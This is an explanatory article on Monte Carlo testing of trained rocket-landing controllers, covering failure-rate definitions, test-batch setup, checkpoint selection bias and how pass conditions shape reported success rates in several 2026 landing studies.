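# Monte Carlo testing of trained controllers: what end-of-episode statistics can and cannot show

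## What is tested: a trained controller, its starting states and its end states

Monte Carlo testing evaluates a control system by simulation. An engineer draws thousands of starting conditions at random, runs the controller from each one in a simulator, and records how each run ends. "Monte Carlo" is the general name for methods that estimate a quantity by random sampling, and here the quantity is usually how often the controller fails. The method is especially important for controllers that a computer has trained by trial and error, because for most of them nobody has a mathematical argument that they are reliable.

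Rocket landing is a convenient example. The vehicle starts high, fast and well off to one side, and it has to reach a small pad slowly and upright before the fuel runs out. A run normally ends at touchdown, when the engineer can measure everything of interest: distance from the pad centre, speed, tilt and remaining fuel.

### How training produces a landing controller

The controller is a function that takes in the vehicle's observations (altitude, velocity, attitude and so on) and returns a command to the engines. Researchers call it a policy. In recent work it is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on thousands of adjustable numbers called weights. Reinforcement learning sets these weights through repeated simulated attempts, without anyone writing down how to land.

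*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Six Degree-of-Freedom Planetary Powered Descent and Landing* (Gaudet, Linares and Furfaro, 2018) describes an early trained controller for a simulated Mars lander. Each simulated attempt, or episode, began with a random starting state: up to 2,000 m downrange of the target, up to 1,000 m to either side, between 2,300 and 2,400 m high, and falling at 70 to 90 m/s. Every 0.2 seconds the controller received an observation and returned a thrust level for each of four engines. The simulator then computed the lander's motion and returned a single number, the reward. An episode ended when the lander reached the ground or tipped too far over. After every 120 episodes the training algorithm adjusted the controller's weights. Training ended after 300,000 episodes, or about 2,500 adjustments.

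During training the policy returns probabilities over commands, so it tries different commands in similar situations. A second network predicts how much reward should follow from each situation. The algorithm makes a command more probable if the reward that follows exceeds the prediction, and less probable if it falls short. Gaudet and colleagues used a version called proximal policy optimization (PPO), which removes the incentive to shift any probability very far in a single update. Early commands are close to random and almost never produce a good landing, so rewarding only good landings would give the policy almost nothing to learn from. They therefore also gave a reward at every step, higher when the lander's velocity was close to a target velocity pointing at the site and lower when the engines burned more fuel, with a bonus for a good landing at the end.

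In symbols, training looks for weights $\theta$ that maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_k \gamma^k r_k\right],$$

where $r_k$ is the reward at step $k$, $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards, and the expectation runs over the random starts and everything else that varies between episodes. This is an average. A policy that lands well from nearly every start and crashes from a few can score very close to the best possible value.

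When training ends, the engineer freezes the weights and usually switches off the random variation in the commands. The test evaluates the resulting fixed function.

### The failure rate

The training distribution, $D$, is the probability distribution from which the simulator drew starting states and disturbances during training. If training ran in stages, $D$ is the distribution for the complete task in the last stage. The terminal state is the vehicle's state when the episode ends, whether by touchdown, timeout or some other means. Before the test, the engineer fixes a list of pass conditions on the terminal state, and an episode fails if it violates any of them.

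Gaudet and colleagues give a typical definition of a soft pinpoint landing, with a position error under 5 m, a speed under 2 m/s directed mostly downward, negligible deviation from upright and no rotation. Because no simulated lander has exactly zero rotation, they allowed up to 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) of pitch or roll and a rotation rate of up to 0.2 radians per second for the landing bonus. They then tested the policy on 10,000 new episodes with the same starting ranges as in training. *DreamLander* (Nehma, Quinn and colleagues, 2026) still cites roughly 5 m and 2 m/s as what autonomous powered landing can achieve, and reports landings within 2 m and below 0.3 m/s for its own simulated Moon lander.

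With the conditions fixed, the failure rate is

$$p = P(\text{the episode fails} \mid \text{start and disturbances drawn from } D).$$

Suppose first that nothing random happens after the start, and that the frozen policy always returns the same command for the same observation. The starting state then fixes the first observation, which fixes the first command, which fixes the next state, and so on down to the ground. Anyone who runs the same start a thousand times will get the same landing a thousand times. Every possible start therefore either lands or fails, and the failing ones form a fixed set $F$. The only randomness is in the engineer's draw. The failure rate is the share of $D$ that falls inside this set:

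$$p = \int_F dD(s) = D(F).$$

Suppose starts are drawn uniformly between 1,000 and 1,500 m from the pad, and the policy misses from every distance between 1,200.0 and 1,200.1 m and lands from everywhere else. The bad strip is 0.1 m wide out of 500, so $p$ is 0.0002, or two failures in ten thousand. A rocket released at 1,200.05 m will miss every time and one released at 1,300 m never will, so $p$ is the probability of drawing a start in the strip. If the engineer had drawn distances between 1,150 and 1,250 m instead, the same policy would have had a failure rate of 0.001, five times higher. A failure rate therefore depends on both the policy and the distribution $D$, and starts that $D$ excludes don't affect it, however badly the policy handles them.

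With gusts and noisy sensors, the same starting position can end in a landing on one run and a crash on the next. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) treats each uncertain parameter as an extra state variable that never changes, so its value becomes part of the starting state. Gusts can be handled the same way if the starting state also includes the whole sequence of random numbers that the simulator will use during the flight. The failing set is then part of a much larger space, but it is still fixed. The paper writes the failure probability as the expected value of an indicator that equals 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, which is the same quantity as $p$. The share of failures in a batch of independent episodes estimates $p$, and confidence bounds can be placed on the sampling error.

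### Why engineers simulate instead of proving

In an older approach from control theory, engineers show that a controlled system is stable by finding a Lyapunov function. This is a quantity, rather like energy, that is zero at the target state and keeps falling along every path the system can take from a given region. If such a function exists, every starting state in the region leads to the target, including those that were never simulated.

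Neural policies usually come without a proof of stability. Part of the reason is that networks train on a finite set of samples, while stability has to hold at every point of the domain (*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data*, 2026). Deciding whether a control loop is asymptotically stable is also NP-hard in general, even when its network has only one neuron (*Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers*, 2025), so no known method avoids a very rapid growth in computing time in the worst cases.

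Stability proofs exist for smaller systems. Researchers train a controller and a Lyapunov function together, use a solver to search for states that violate the stability condition, retrain on any it finds, and stop once the solver proves that none remain. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) describes a fast branch-and-bound verifier, which splits a region of states into pieces and bounds the behaviour on each, and demonstrates it on six simulated systems. The paper also notes that the computation grows rapidly with the number of state variables and can become intractable. As a rough illustration, cutting each axis into ten gives 100 boxes for two variables and a trillion for twelve, the number needed to describe the position, velocity, attitude and rotation of a rigid body. Real verifiers split unevenly and do much better than this, but they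 face the same kind of growth. A landing also ends at contact, so a stability proof would still need a separate bound on speed and tilt at that instant. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) notes that formal verification may be impossible and real-world tests may be dangerous during development, which leaves engineers with simulation.

In 2018 Gaudet and colleagues argued that the missing stability guarantee was not a major problem. They wrote that optimal control, linear control and Lyapunov methods guarantee stability only if the model accurately represents the real system. They pointed to recent work on Mars descent that held the lander's mass or inertia constant, although a lander burns fuel as it descends. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, can train and test in the most detailed simulator available, because the algorithm doesn't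 need tractable equations.

Gaudet and colleagues are right that a proof about a set of equations applies to a vehicle only as far as the equations match the vehicle. But a simulated test depends on its model in the same way, and it covers only the sampled starting states, while a proof covers a whole region. Testers also may not use a detailed simulator. Gaudet and colleagues themselves modelled the lander as an ellipsoid of uniform density and the wind as a random force. Their argument reduces the advantage of a proof over a simulated test but does not eliminate it.

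### The two landing studies of October 2026

Two preprints by Chowdhury and Joshi (2026) provide examples of Monte Carlo testing with 100,000 episodes. *Curriculum-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Far-Range Rocket Landing* (the disturbance-free landing study) describes a policy trained to fly a rocket to a distant pad without weather. *Curriculum-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robust Autonomous Rocket Landing under Atmospheric Uncertainty* (the weather landing study) adds wind, sensor noise and vehicle errors to the same task.

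The rocket starts 1,000 to 1,500 simulator units from the pad centre, on average about 78 times the pad's radius of 16. These units do not translate into metres. The simulator advances 60 frames per second, and every three frames the policy reads 29 numbers and picks one of 18 commands: engine on or off, combined with one of three pitch commands and one of three roll commands. The policy is a small network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Training used PPO in three stages. The policy first learned to reach a hover point high above the pad, then to descend softly from close by, and finally to do the whole flight, with some episodes from the earlier stages mixed in to preserve those skills.

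| | Disturbance-free study | Weather study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting distance (units) | 1,000 to 1,500 | 1,000 to 1,500 |
| Starting altitude (units) | mean 1,100, SD 115 | 900 to 1,300 |
| Starting vertical velocity (units/frame) | mean −0.85, SD 0.37 | −1.5 to −0.2 |
| Starting attitude | tilt: mean 15.3°, SD 5.6° | pitch and roll offsets within ±20° |
| Random during flight | nothing | wind drift, turbulence, gusts, sensor noise |
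| Vehicle errors, at most | none | thrust ±6%, drag ±25%, commands up to 2 frames late, and others |
| Pass: distance from pad centre | ≤ 16 | ≤ 16 |
| Pass: horizontal speed | ≤ 0.25 | ≤ 0.25 |
| Pass: downward speed | ≤ 0.15 | ≤ 0.20 |
| Pass: tilt | ≤ 10° | no condition |
| Training decisions | 14.5 million | 16 million |
| Success in 100,000 episodes | 99.98% | 96.656% |

The starting states appear to be the same in both. A uniform draw between 900 and 1,300 has a mean of 1,100 and a standard deviation (SD) of 115.5, and one between −1.5 and −0.2 has a mean of −0.85 and an SD of 0.375. These values match the disturbance-free figures almost exactly.

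In the weather study, a single severity level between 0 and 1 scales the disturbances. The simulator sets it to zero in 15% of episodes and otherwise draws it uniformly. At full severity, the mean wind at the reference altitude is between 0.6 and 1.5 units per frame, and the upper figure equals the fastest starting descent speed. The policy has no wind reading, so it has to react to the drift it observes. $D$ in this study is therefore a joint distribution over starts, severity, hardware errors and all air disturbances during the flight.

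The two studies tested different networks under different pass conditions, so the gap between 99.98% and 96.656% does not measure the effect of bad weather. The networks also fly differently, with episodes averaging about 49 seconds in the disturbance-free study and successful episodes averaging about 26 seconds in the weather study.

A batch of 100,000 episodes also does not map the starting states in any detail. Eight numbers describe a starting state (distance, bearing, altitude, vertical speed, horizontal speed and its direction, pitch, roll), and an evenly spaced grid of 100,000 points in eight dimensions has only about four points per axis. Training puts very little pressure on the remaining failures because they barely change the average reward. In the disturbance-free study, a successful touchdown earns at most 55 points and the penalty for a crash is at most 51, before both are scaled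 by the same factor. At a 99.98% success rate, one episode in 5,000 ends in a crash, which lowers the average touchdown reward by about 0.02 points.

The studies are weak evidence about rockets, and Chowdhury and Joshi largely say so. Each study tests one trained policy. Retraining from a different random seed would produce a different network that fails from a different set of starting states, and neither batch of tests can show how different. Chowdhury and Joshi ask readers to treat the disturbance-free result as performance within the tested simulation, not as evidence of real-world reliability. In the weather study, they describe their disturbance ranges as engineering choices that aren't calibrated to flight data, and their simulator as simplified and not a validated model of any vehicle.

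## Setting up the test batch

The engineer has to settle both the policy and the distribution before the first episode runs, and both are easy to leave vague.

### Freezing the policy

Freezing the policy mostly means keeping the network's saved weights fixed, but anything else fitted to data must stay fixed too. Many training programs rescale each observation by a running mean and standard deviation. If these keep updating during the test, the policy changes while the engineer is measuring it. The disturbance-free landing study avoids this problem by using fixed scalings.

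The engineer also has to decide how the policy picks its commands. In a test, it can keep drawing them from the network's probabilities, as in training, or it can always take the most probable command. These are different controllers with different failure rates. An episode in the disturbance-free study lasts about 985 decisions, so if the most probable command has a probability of 99.9% at every decision, a policy that draws its commands will depart from it about once per flight. Most departures last a twentieth of a second and do no harm. One just before touchdown might, so the same starting state can lead to a landing on one run and a crash on the next, even without weather.

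PPO improves the average reward of a policy that samples its commands at random, so always taking the most probable command isn't automatically safer. It is sensible to test the controller in the same mode it will use in flight. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry*, Fabisch, Laux and colleagues (2026) report switching off exploration noise when they evaluated their controllers under nominal conditions. Chowdhury and Joshi describe the older policy they compare against as deterministic, but they don't say which mode they used for their own.

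### Writing down the distribution

Describing a test batch as "the same as in training" does not specify it, because training can mix different kinds of episodes. In both landing studies, 80% of the episodes in the last training stage were full far-range landings. The other 20% repeated tasks from the earlier stages, split evenly between approaches to the hover point and descents from close to the pad.

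The test batches appear to leave out these rehearsals. Starts in the disturbance-free batch averaged 1,250 units from the pad; if a tenth of them had been near the pad, the average would have been about 1,125. In the weather batch, starting distances range from 1,000 to 1,500 units, and no episode ends in a hover. Leaving out the rehearsals is right for measuring how well the policy lands from far away, but it changes the measured failure rate. If the weather policy never failed a rehearsal task, testing the same network on the full mixture would have given a failure rate of 2.68% instead of the published 3.34%.

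The weather study's 15% share of calm episodes has a similar effect. Chowdhury and Joshi chose it so that the network would keep training in easy conditions, not to reflect how often the air is calm at a landing site. The policy failed in 1.16% of the calm test episodes and 3.74% of the others. If half the episodes had been calm, the overall failure rate would have been about 2.45%.

The training distribution also changed within each stage, as the maximum severity rose from 0 to 1 over the first half and then stayed at 1. If episodes were of similar length throughout, the most severe fifth of the range made up about 9% of episodes over the whole last stage, compared with 17% in the test. The test used the final distribution, which is the natural choice, but readers can tell this only because the paper gives the schedule and the counts.

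A usable specification therefore gives the range and distribution shape of every random quantity, identifies the quantities that vary together, and gives the share of each component in a mixture. A tester can check the sampler against it by counting episodes. For example, the weather batch should contain about 15,000 calm episodes and 17,000 in each fifth of the severity range. It contains 15,218 calm episodes and between 16,825 and 17,097 in each fifth, and differences of this size are normal for random sampling.

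### Seeds and records

A simulator's random numbers come from a generator that turns a starting number, the seed, into a fixed sequence. Running the same software with the same seed reproduces the same episode, so the list of seeds identifies the batch. Each test episode needs its own seed, which should be one that nobody used in training or tuning.

Running simulators in parallel can accidentally duplicate episodes. If a tester starts eight copies of the simulator from the same seed, a batch of 100,000 episodes contains only 12,500 distinct ones, each repeated eight times. The failure rate will look normal, but error bars calculated from all 100,000 episodes will be too narrow by a factor of about 2.8.

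Every episode then goes into the log, with its seed, starting state, disturbances, outcome and terminal state. In the weather study, 107 episodes ran out of time, and Chowdhury and Joshi counted them as failures to land. Dropping them as "incomplete" would have raised the success rate from 96.656% to 96.760%. That shift is nearly as large as the study's quoted sampling error of about 0.11 points, and dropping timeouts always raises the success rate. Of the 107 timeouts, 105 came from the most severe fifth of the weather, so they were far from a random sample.

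A test can unintentionally leave out slow episodes if it runs several simulators at once and stops as soon as enough episodes have finished, because the episodes still running are disproportionately the long ones. In the weather study, a successful flight takes 26 seconds on average, but the time limit is 160 seconds. With eight simulators, the omission hardly matters over 100,000 episodes but can matter over 100. Giving each simulator a fixed list of seeds and waiting for every episode to finish prevents it.

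Some episodes abort because the simulator breaks, for instance when a number overflows. The tester should fix the fault and rerun the same seed. If the episode aborts again, it counts as a failure until somebody can explain the abort. Replacing the episode with a fresh draw removes a possibly difficult start, so the batch no longer represents the specified distribution.

### New samples and a new distribution

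New seeds give new starting states, but from the same region as before. Wang (2026), in *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization*, trained a network to satisfy the equations of an optimal descent, without rewards or example trajectories. In training, the lander started 800 to 1,200 m up, 50 to 150 m east and 150 to 250 m north of the site, with a mass of 9 to 11 tonnes. It was moving away from the site at 5 to 15 m/s eastward, with the same range of speeds northward. Each training step used 256 fresh draws from these ranges. Wang then compared the finished network with a conventional solver at six chosen starts and ran 80 further Monte Carlo simulations across the same ranges.

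The 80 runs test interpolation, meaning whether the network can land from starts that lie among those it trained on. This matters because a network can behave badly between its training points. More draws from the same box can't show whether the network transfers to other conditions, because the box contains no lander that starts west of the site, drifts towards it or weighs 12 tonnes. Mirror-image starts are physically just as hard, but nothing constrains the network to handle them equally well.

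A batch can also mix interpolation tests with transfer tests. Fabisch and colleagues trained controllers to hold the attitude of a spacecraft as it falls through the atmosphere. Among other quantities, they varied the bandwidth of the flaps, which measures how quickly the flaps follow a command. In a comparison of training schedules, they trained only on bandwidths between 25 and 30 rad/s, because lower bandwidths made learning hard, but tested between 12 and 30 rad/s. About 72% of uniform draws from the test range fall outside that training range. A single success rate for such a batch averages the interpolation and transfer results, so it is better to report them separately.

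### What varies between flights and what stays fixed

In the NASA technical paper *Applying Monte Carlo Simulation to Launch Vehicle Design and Requirements Analysis* (2010), Hanson and Beard separate quantities that vary from flight to flight, such as wind, from quantities that are fixed but not known exactly before flight, such as the drag of a particular rocket shape. A simulator can draw both from a random number generator using code that looks the same, but the results mean different things.

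Let $e$ stand for all the fixed unknowns of a vehicle, such as its thrust error and drag error. Its own failure rate, over all the weather it might meet, is

$$p(e) = P(\text{the episode fails} \mid e).$$

A batch that draws a new $e$ for every episode estimates the average of $p(e)$ over all the vehicles that might exist. Suppose 3% of possible vehicles have a weak engine and fail on half their flights, and the rest fail on one flight in a thousand. The pooled failure rate is

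$$0.03 \times 0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.001 \approx 0.016.$$

A report would then give a success rate of 98.4%, although no vehicle has that rate, because each one is either very good or crashes half the time. The average might reasonably matter to insurers covering a large fleet whose engine errors are independent. But if every vehicle shares the unknown, such as the drag of the design, the fleet is either all good or all bad.

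The usual remedy is to use two loops. The tester draws a vehicle, flies it many times in different weather, records its failure rate, and then draws the next one. With 200 vehicles and 500 flights each, the total is again 100,000 episodes. About six of the vehicles in the example would have weak engines, and each would fail around 250 times, which would be hard to miss. In the pooled batch, every vehicle flies once, so none can show more than one failure. A tester could still find the pattern there by sorting the episodes by thrust error, but only if they had logged the errors and thought to look. However, two loops test far fewer vehicles, and a flaw that affects one vehicle in a thousand would be missing from a sample of 200 about 82% of the time.

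The weather landing study varies all its disturbances together, with new values for thrust, drag, engine alignment, steering strength and command delay in each episode. The severity level scales these hardware errors along with the wind, so every calm episode simulates a rocket with no hardware errors. A real engine that delivers 6% too little thrust will do so on a calm day as well, but the batch contains no such flight. The 1.16% failure rate in calm air therefore applies only to a rocket without hardware errors. Chowdhury and Joshi acknowledge that the shared severity level prevents them from separating the effects of individual disturbances, and they propose experiments that vary one family of disturbances at a time.

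### Choosing a checkpoint

Training programs save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and the last one is not always the best. Fabisch and colleagues saw instability after about four million training steps in some of their experiments and stopped at five million. They saved a checkpoint every 200,000 steps and scored each on 30 contexts, where a context is one combination of mass, inertia and flap bandwidth. They kept the checkpoint whose worst result was highest, then tested it on 100 contexts. This procedure is sound as long as none of the 30 contexts are among the 100.

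Running every checkpoint on the final test and reporting the best score tends to overstate the success rate. Five million training steps give 25 checkpoints. Suppose each has a true success rate of 95% and flies 100 test episodes, and that their scores vary independently. The best score will average 98.7, with a 61% chance of being 99 or 100. The reported failure rate would therefore average about 1.3%, when the true rate is 5%.

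Larger batches shrink this bias, but it can still be large when failures are rare. If 25 checkpoints each fail in 20 of 100,000 episodes on average, the luckiest will fail in about 12. The selected network would then appear to fail 40% less often than it does. In practice, neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other and fail from some of the same starts, so the bias is smaller if they are all tested from the same set of starts. In the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi don't say how they chose the network they tested.

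Selection can also be less obvious, as when an engineer sees a poor test result, adjusts the reward, retrains and runs the same seeds again. This uses the test batch for tuning. In simulation, the engineer can fix this with only more computing time, by drawing a new batch and running it once after all the choices are final.

### One training run or several

Training again from a different seed would produce a different network. This doesn't affect a test of one particular network that is going to fly, because that network's own batch estimates its failure rate. But in a test of whether a training method produces reliable controllers, each trained network is one observation, however many episodes it flies.

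The re-entry study shows how much results can change between runs. Fabisch and colleagues compared a conventional controller, networks that steered alone, and hybrids that added a network's output to the conventional controller's. They trained three controllers of each learned type and tested them all in 100 contexts. The success rate is the share of contexts in which the controller followed the whole trajectory. The controller's error was below the value in the error columns 98% of the time.

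| Controller | Training seed | Success | Angle-of-attack error, 98th percentile | Bank-angle error, 98th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | none | 79% | 2.96° | 2.35° |
| Hybrid | 0 | 93% | 0.59° | 0.87° |
| Hybrid | 1 | 93% | 0.83° | 1.11° |
| Hybrid | 2 | 94% | 0.71° | 1.19° |
| Network alone | 0 | 100% | 0.86° | 2.19° |
| Network alone | 1 | 99% | 0.84° | 2.57° |
| Network alone | 2 | 98% | 0.80° | 1.49° |

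The success rates barely depend on the seed, and all six learned controllers beat the conventional one on angle of attack. On bank angle, the third network's large errors were much smaller than the conventional controller's, but the second network's were slightly bigger. A team that trained only once could therefore have published that the learned controller handled bank angle better or that it handled it worse. Even three runs give little evidence of how often training goes badly wrong.

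Training time is the main reason for testing so few runs. Fabisch and colleagues needed about 48 hours for one run of ten million steps with their best algorithm, and about 3,000 hours in total to train ten seeds of four algorithms in two control designs. Extra test episodes take much less time but can't substitute for extra training runs. At a success rate of 99.98%, the sampling error from 100,000 episodes has a standard deviation of about 0.0045 percentage points. If retraining typically changed the success rate by half a percentage point, that variation would be over a hundred times larger than the sampling error, and a batch of a million episodes would not reduce it. Both landing studies list further training seeds as future work.

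### Comparing two controllers

In a fair comparison, both controllers fly from the same starts, through the same disturbances, with the same pass conditions. In the disturbance-free study, Chowdhury and Joshi report 99.98% success for their policy, against 68.31% for one that Chowdhury and others published in 2024. Their account of the older policy's test is inconsistent. They say that both policies were evaluated on the test set and that the older one started almost directly above the pad, but elsewhere they say it failed because it couldn't cross the long distance.

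The published averages give some evidence that the older policy started close to the pad. It finished 13.10 units from the pad centre on average, with a standard deviation of 5.1. If those figures cover the whole batch, at most 0.34% of episodes can have ended more than 100 units away, whatever the shape of the distribution. But 31.69% of episodes failed, so being stranded far from the pad can't explain most of the failures.

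Its touchdown speed reveals a further mismatch. The mean was 0.190 units per frame with a standard deviation of 0.045, and the study's limit is 0.15. Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, bounds the share of episodes within the limit:

$$P(v \le 0.15) \le \frac{0.045^2}{0.045^2 + (0.190 - 0.15)^2} \approx 0.56.$$

At most 56% of the landings can have met the speed condition, but 68.31% counted as successes. So either the older policy had a looser speed limit or one of the printed figures is wrong. Chowdhury and Joshi point out that the confidence intervals of the two success rates don't overlap, and call the improvement statistically decisive as far as sampling error goes. That is correct, but the intervals don't account for different starts or pass conditions. The 31.67-point gap is therefore poor evidence for the new training method, even if the new policy is much better.

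Matching also makes a comparison more precise. Suppose policy A fails in 300 of 10,000 episodes and policy B in 250. With separate starts, the difference of 0.5 percentage points has a standard error of 0.23, so it could plausibly be luck. Now suppose both fly the same 10,000 seeds, and 230 of the starts defeat both. Then A alone fails on 70 and B alone on 20. Only these 90 episodes bear on the difference, and its standard error falls to about

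$$\frac{\sqrt{70 + 20}}{10{,}000} \approx 0.095 \text{ percentage points}.$$

The same difference is now more than five standard errors from zero.

Two policies tested with the same seed can still meet different gusts. This happens when a single stream of random numbers supplies everything in the simulation and the two flights draw from it differently. Generating the whole gust sequence before the flight, up to the time limit, prevents this.

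Fabisch and colleagues describe a single set of 100 test contexts for all their controllers. The conventional controller failed in 21 contexts, and the weakest of the three networks that steered alone failed in two. Because the contexts were the same, that network must have succeeded in at least 19 of the 21 where the conventional controller failed, which could not be inferred from separate batches.

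## Turning requirements into pass and fail conditions

To set pass conditions, the tester has to translate a requirement such as "land safely" into measurable limits on the terminal state. Adding or moving one limit can change the success rate by far more than the sampling error.

### What the limits protect

The position limit requires the rocket to land on a surface that can support it, since there may be slopes, soft ground or equipment beyond the pad. Both landing studies set the limit at the pad's radius of 16 units. A rocket 15.9 units from the center therefore passes, although some of its legs would probably be over the edge. A stricter rule would subtract the reach of the legs from the radius.

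The limit on downward speed protects the legs and the structure, which must absorb the impact energy. That energy grows with the square of the speed. Under the simulator's gravity of 0.007 units per frame squared, touching down at 0.15 units per frame is like a drop of 1.6 units, and touching down at 0.20 is like a drop of 2.9 units.

Horizontal speed, tilt and rotation rate all matter because the rocket can fall over. Suppose its centre of mass is 10 m up and its legs reach 4 m out to each side. At rest, it topples if it leans more than 21.8 degrees. If it lands upright while drifting sideways and the leading foot catches on the ground, it pivots about that foot and topples if it has enough energy to lift its centre of mass by 0.77 m. If all the mass is concentrated at the centre of mass, this takes a drift of about 4.2 m/s. If the rocket already leans 10 degrees in the direction of the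 drift, the lift is only 0.23 m and 2.2 m/s is enough. Any rotation in the same direction reduces the margin further. Gaudet and colleagues limited the rotation rate in their Mars landings, but neither of the October 2026 studies includes rotation rate in its success rule.

Remaining fuel matters because the rocket has to fly further than planned if something blocks the pad or a late gust pushes it away. In the landing simulators, the engine burns 12 units of fuel per second when firing and has to fire about a third of the time to hover. A reserve of 100 units, a tenth of the tank, is therefore enough to hover for roughly 25 seconds. Neither study requires a reserve, so a rocket can pass even if it lands with almost no fuel left.

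### All conditions in the same episode

A rocket that lands gently beside the pad has failed, and so has one that hits the centre of the pad too fast. The weather landing study therefore scores episode $i$ as

$$Y_i = \mathbb{1}[d_i \le 16]\;\mathbb{1}[v_{\text{down},i} \le 0.20]\;\mathbb{1}[v_{h,i} \le 0.25],$$

where $d$ is the distance from the pad centre, $v_{\text{down}}$ and $v_h$ are the downward and horizontal speeds, and each bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The success rate is the average of $Y_i$.

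Separate pass rates for each condition don't determine this average. If two conditions each hold in 95% of episodes, both hold together in 95% if the same episodes break both, but in only 90% if different episodes break each one. Chowdhury and Joshi give the combinations for the 3,237 touchdowns that failed in the weather study:

| Limits broken | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Position only | 2,677 |
| Position and both speeds | 366 |
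| Position and horizontal speed | 69 |
| Position and downward speed | 67 |
| Downward speed only | 41 |
| Both speeds | 17 |
| Horizontal speed only | 0 |

Position was out of limits in 3,179 of these touchdowns, downward speed in 491 and horizontal speed in 452. Those counts add up to 4,122. If the three conditions were independent, about 4,090 touchdowns would be expected to fail. The true number is lower because most of the rockets that came in too fast also missed the pad.

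The table also shows how much each limit affects the success rate. Removing the position limit would turn 2,677 failures into successes and raise the success rate to 99.3%. Removing the limit on downward speed would add only 41 successes, and removing the one on horizontal speed would add none. In the disturbance-free study, Chowdhury and Joshi found that in all 20 failures the rocket missed the pad but met the other three conditions. Both headline figures therefore mostly measure how often the rocket hits the pad.

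### The landing at 50.71 degrees

In the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi recorded tilt but left it out of the success rule. One of the 96,656 "successful" rockets touched down 50.71 degrees from vertical. To stay standing at that angle, its legs would have to extend outward 1.2 times the height of its centre of mass. Chowdhury and Joshi point out this landing and warn against reading 96.656% as a rate of upright landings. They define a stricter success rate with a 10-degree tilt limit but don't report its value, because it requires a count of the episodes that meet all four conditions.

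Their published figures are still enough to put bounds on it. Among the successes, tilt has a mean of 4.932 degrees, a standard deviation of 2.806 and a 95th percentile of 10.149, meaning that 5% of the successes tilted by at least that much. All of those exceed 10 degrees, so at most 95% of the successes can meet the limit. As a share of all episodes, that is

$$0.95 \times 96.656\% \approx 91.8\%.$$

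At least 4,800 of the published successes would therefore become failures, more than the 3,344 episodes that failed under the original rule. The failure rate would rise from 3.3% to at least 8.2%.

The lower bound comes from Cantelli's inequality, which also gave the limit on the older policy's touchdown speeds. Let $X$ be the tilt of a successful landing, with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $a$ be the distance from the mean up to the limit. If $X - \mu \ge a$, then for any $t \ge 0$ it is also true that $(X - \mu + t)^2 \ge (a + t)^2$. The average of the left-hand side is $\sigma^2 + t^2$, and a non-negative quantity with a given average can't often be much larger than that average (Markov's inequality). This gives

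$$P(X - \mu \ge a) \le \frac{\sigma^2 + t^2}{(a + t)^2}.$$

The bound is tightest at $t = \sigma^2/a$, where it becomes $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2 + a^2)$. Here $a = 10 - 4.932 = 5.068$, so

$$P(X \ge 10) \le \frac{2.806^2}{2.806^2 + 5.068^2} \approx 0.235.$$

At least 76.5% of the successes are therefore within 10 degrees, which is about 74.0% of all episodes.

The true four-condition success rate is probably close to the top of the range from 74.0% to 91.8%. Only 5% of the successes tilted by more than 10.149 degrees, so for the rate to be as low as 74.0%, another 18% or so would have to fall between 10 and 10.149 degrees, which would be a very strange distribution. The median tilt is 4.390 degrees, so each degree between the median and the 95th percentile contains about 7.8% of the successes on average. If the density just above 10 degrees is no higher than that, at most 1.2% of the successes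 fall between 10 and 10.149 degrees, and the four-condition success rate is at least 90.7%.

The reward did little to discourage landing at a steep tilt. In the last training stage, Chowdhury and Joshi removed the tilt penalties applied at each step, because the rocket has to lean to steer. Tilt still lowered the reward at touchdown, but a landing at 50.71 degrees that met the other conditions earned between 20 and 30 points out of 55, while a crash brought a penalty of at least 15 points.

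The policy in the disturbance-free study also trained without step-by-step tilt penalties in its last stage, and its training environment didn't require an upright touchdown either. Its average tilt at touchdown was still only 0.4 degrees. Chowdhury and Joshi applied the 10-degree limit to the recorded touchdown states, and all 100,000 landings met it. Applying the limit to the weather study's records would replace the bounds with an exact figure.

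### Moving a threshold

The two studies also set different limits on downward speed, 0.15 units per frame without weather and 0.20 with it. In the weather study, the 95th percentile of downward speed among successes is 0.1470, so at least 95% of them would also meet the 0.15 limit. Adopting that limit would lower the success rate by at most 4.8 percentage points.

The same 100,000 flights can therefore produce quite different headlines:

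| Pass conditions applied to the weather study | Success rate |
|---|---|
| As published | 96.656% |
| Downward speed at most 0.15 | 91.8% to 96.7% |
| Tilt at most 10° | 74.0% to 91.8% |
| Both changes | 69.1% to 91.8% |

For the lower bound in the last row, at most 23.5% of the successes exceed the tilt limit and at most 5% exceed the speed limit, so at least 71.5% meet both limits.

With both changes, the pass conditions match those of the disturbance-free study, where the success rate was 99.98%. The gap between the two policies would then be more than 8 percentage points, rather than the published 3.3, although the comparison would still be between different networks.

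A success rate near 100% can also depend heavily on the limit. In the disturbance-free study, downward speed at touchdown averaged 0.1057 units per frame with a standard deviation of 0.0141, and every landing met the limit of 0.15. If the legs could take only 0.10, at most 86% of the same landings would pass, by Cantelli's inequality. The 0.15 limit came from an older version of the simulator. For a real rocket, the limits should come from the strength of the legs, the shape of the vehicle and the condition of the pad.

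If the limits aren't fixed in advance, someone who has already seen the results of the weather batch could add a tilt limit of 51 degrees and report four conditions instead of three without reducing the number of successes.

### Averages over successes only

Pass conditions also affect the other statistics in a report. In the weather study, Chowdhury and Joshi clearly state that they calculate touchdown quality from the 96,656 successes alone. The mean miss distance is 6.896 units. None of the distances in this average can exceed 16 units, because any larger miss counts as a failure. If the 3,179 rockets that missed the pad came down 100 units from its centre on average, the mean over all touchdowns would be about 9.9 units.

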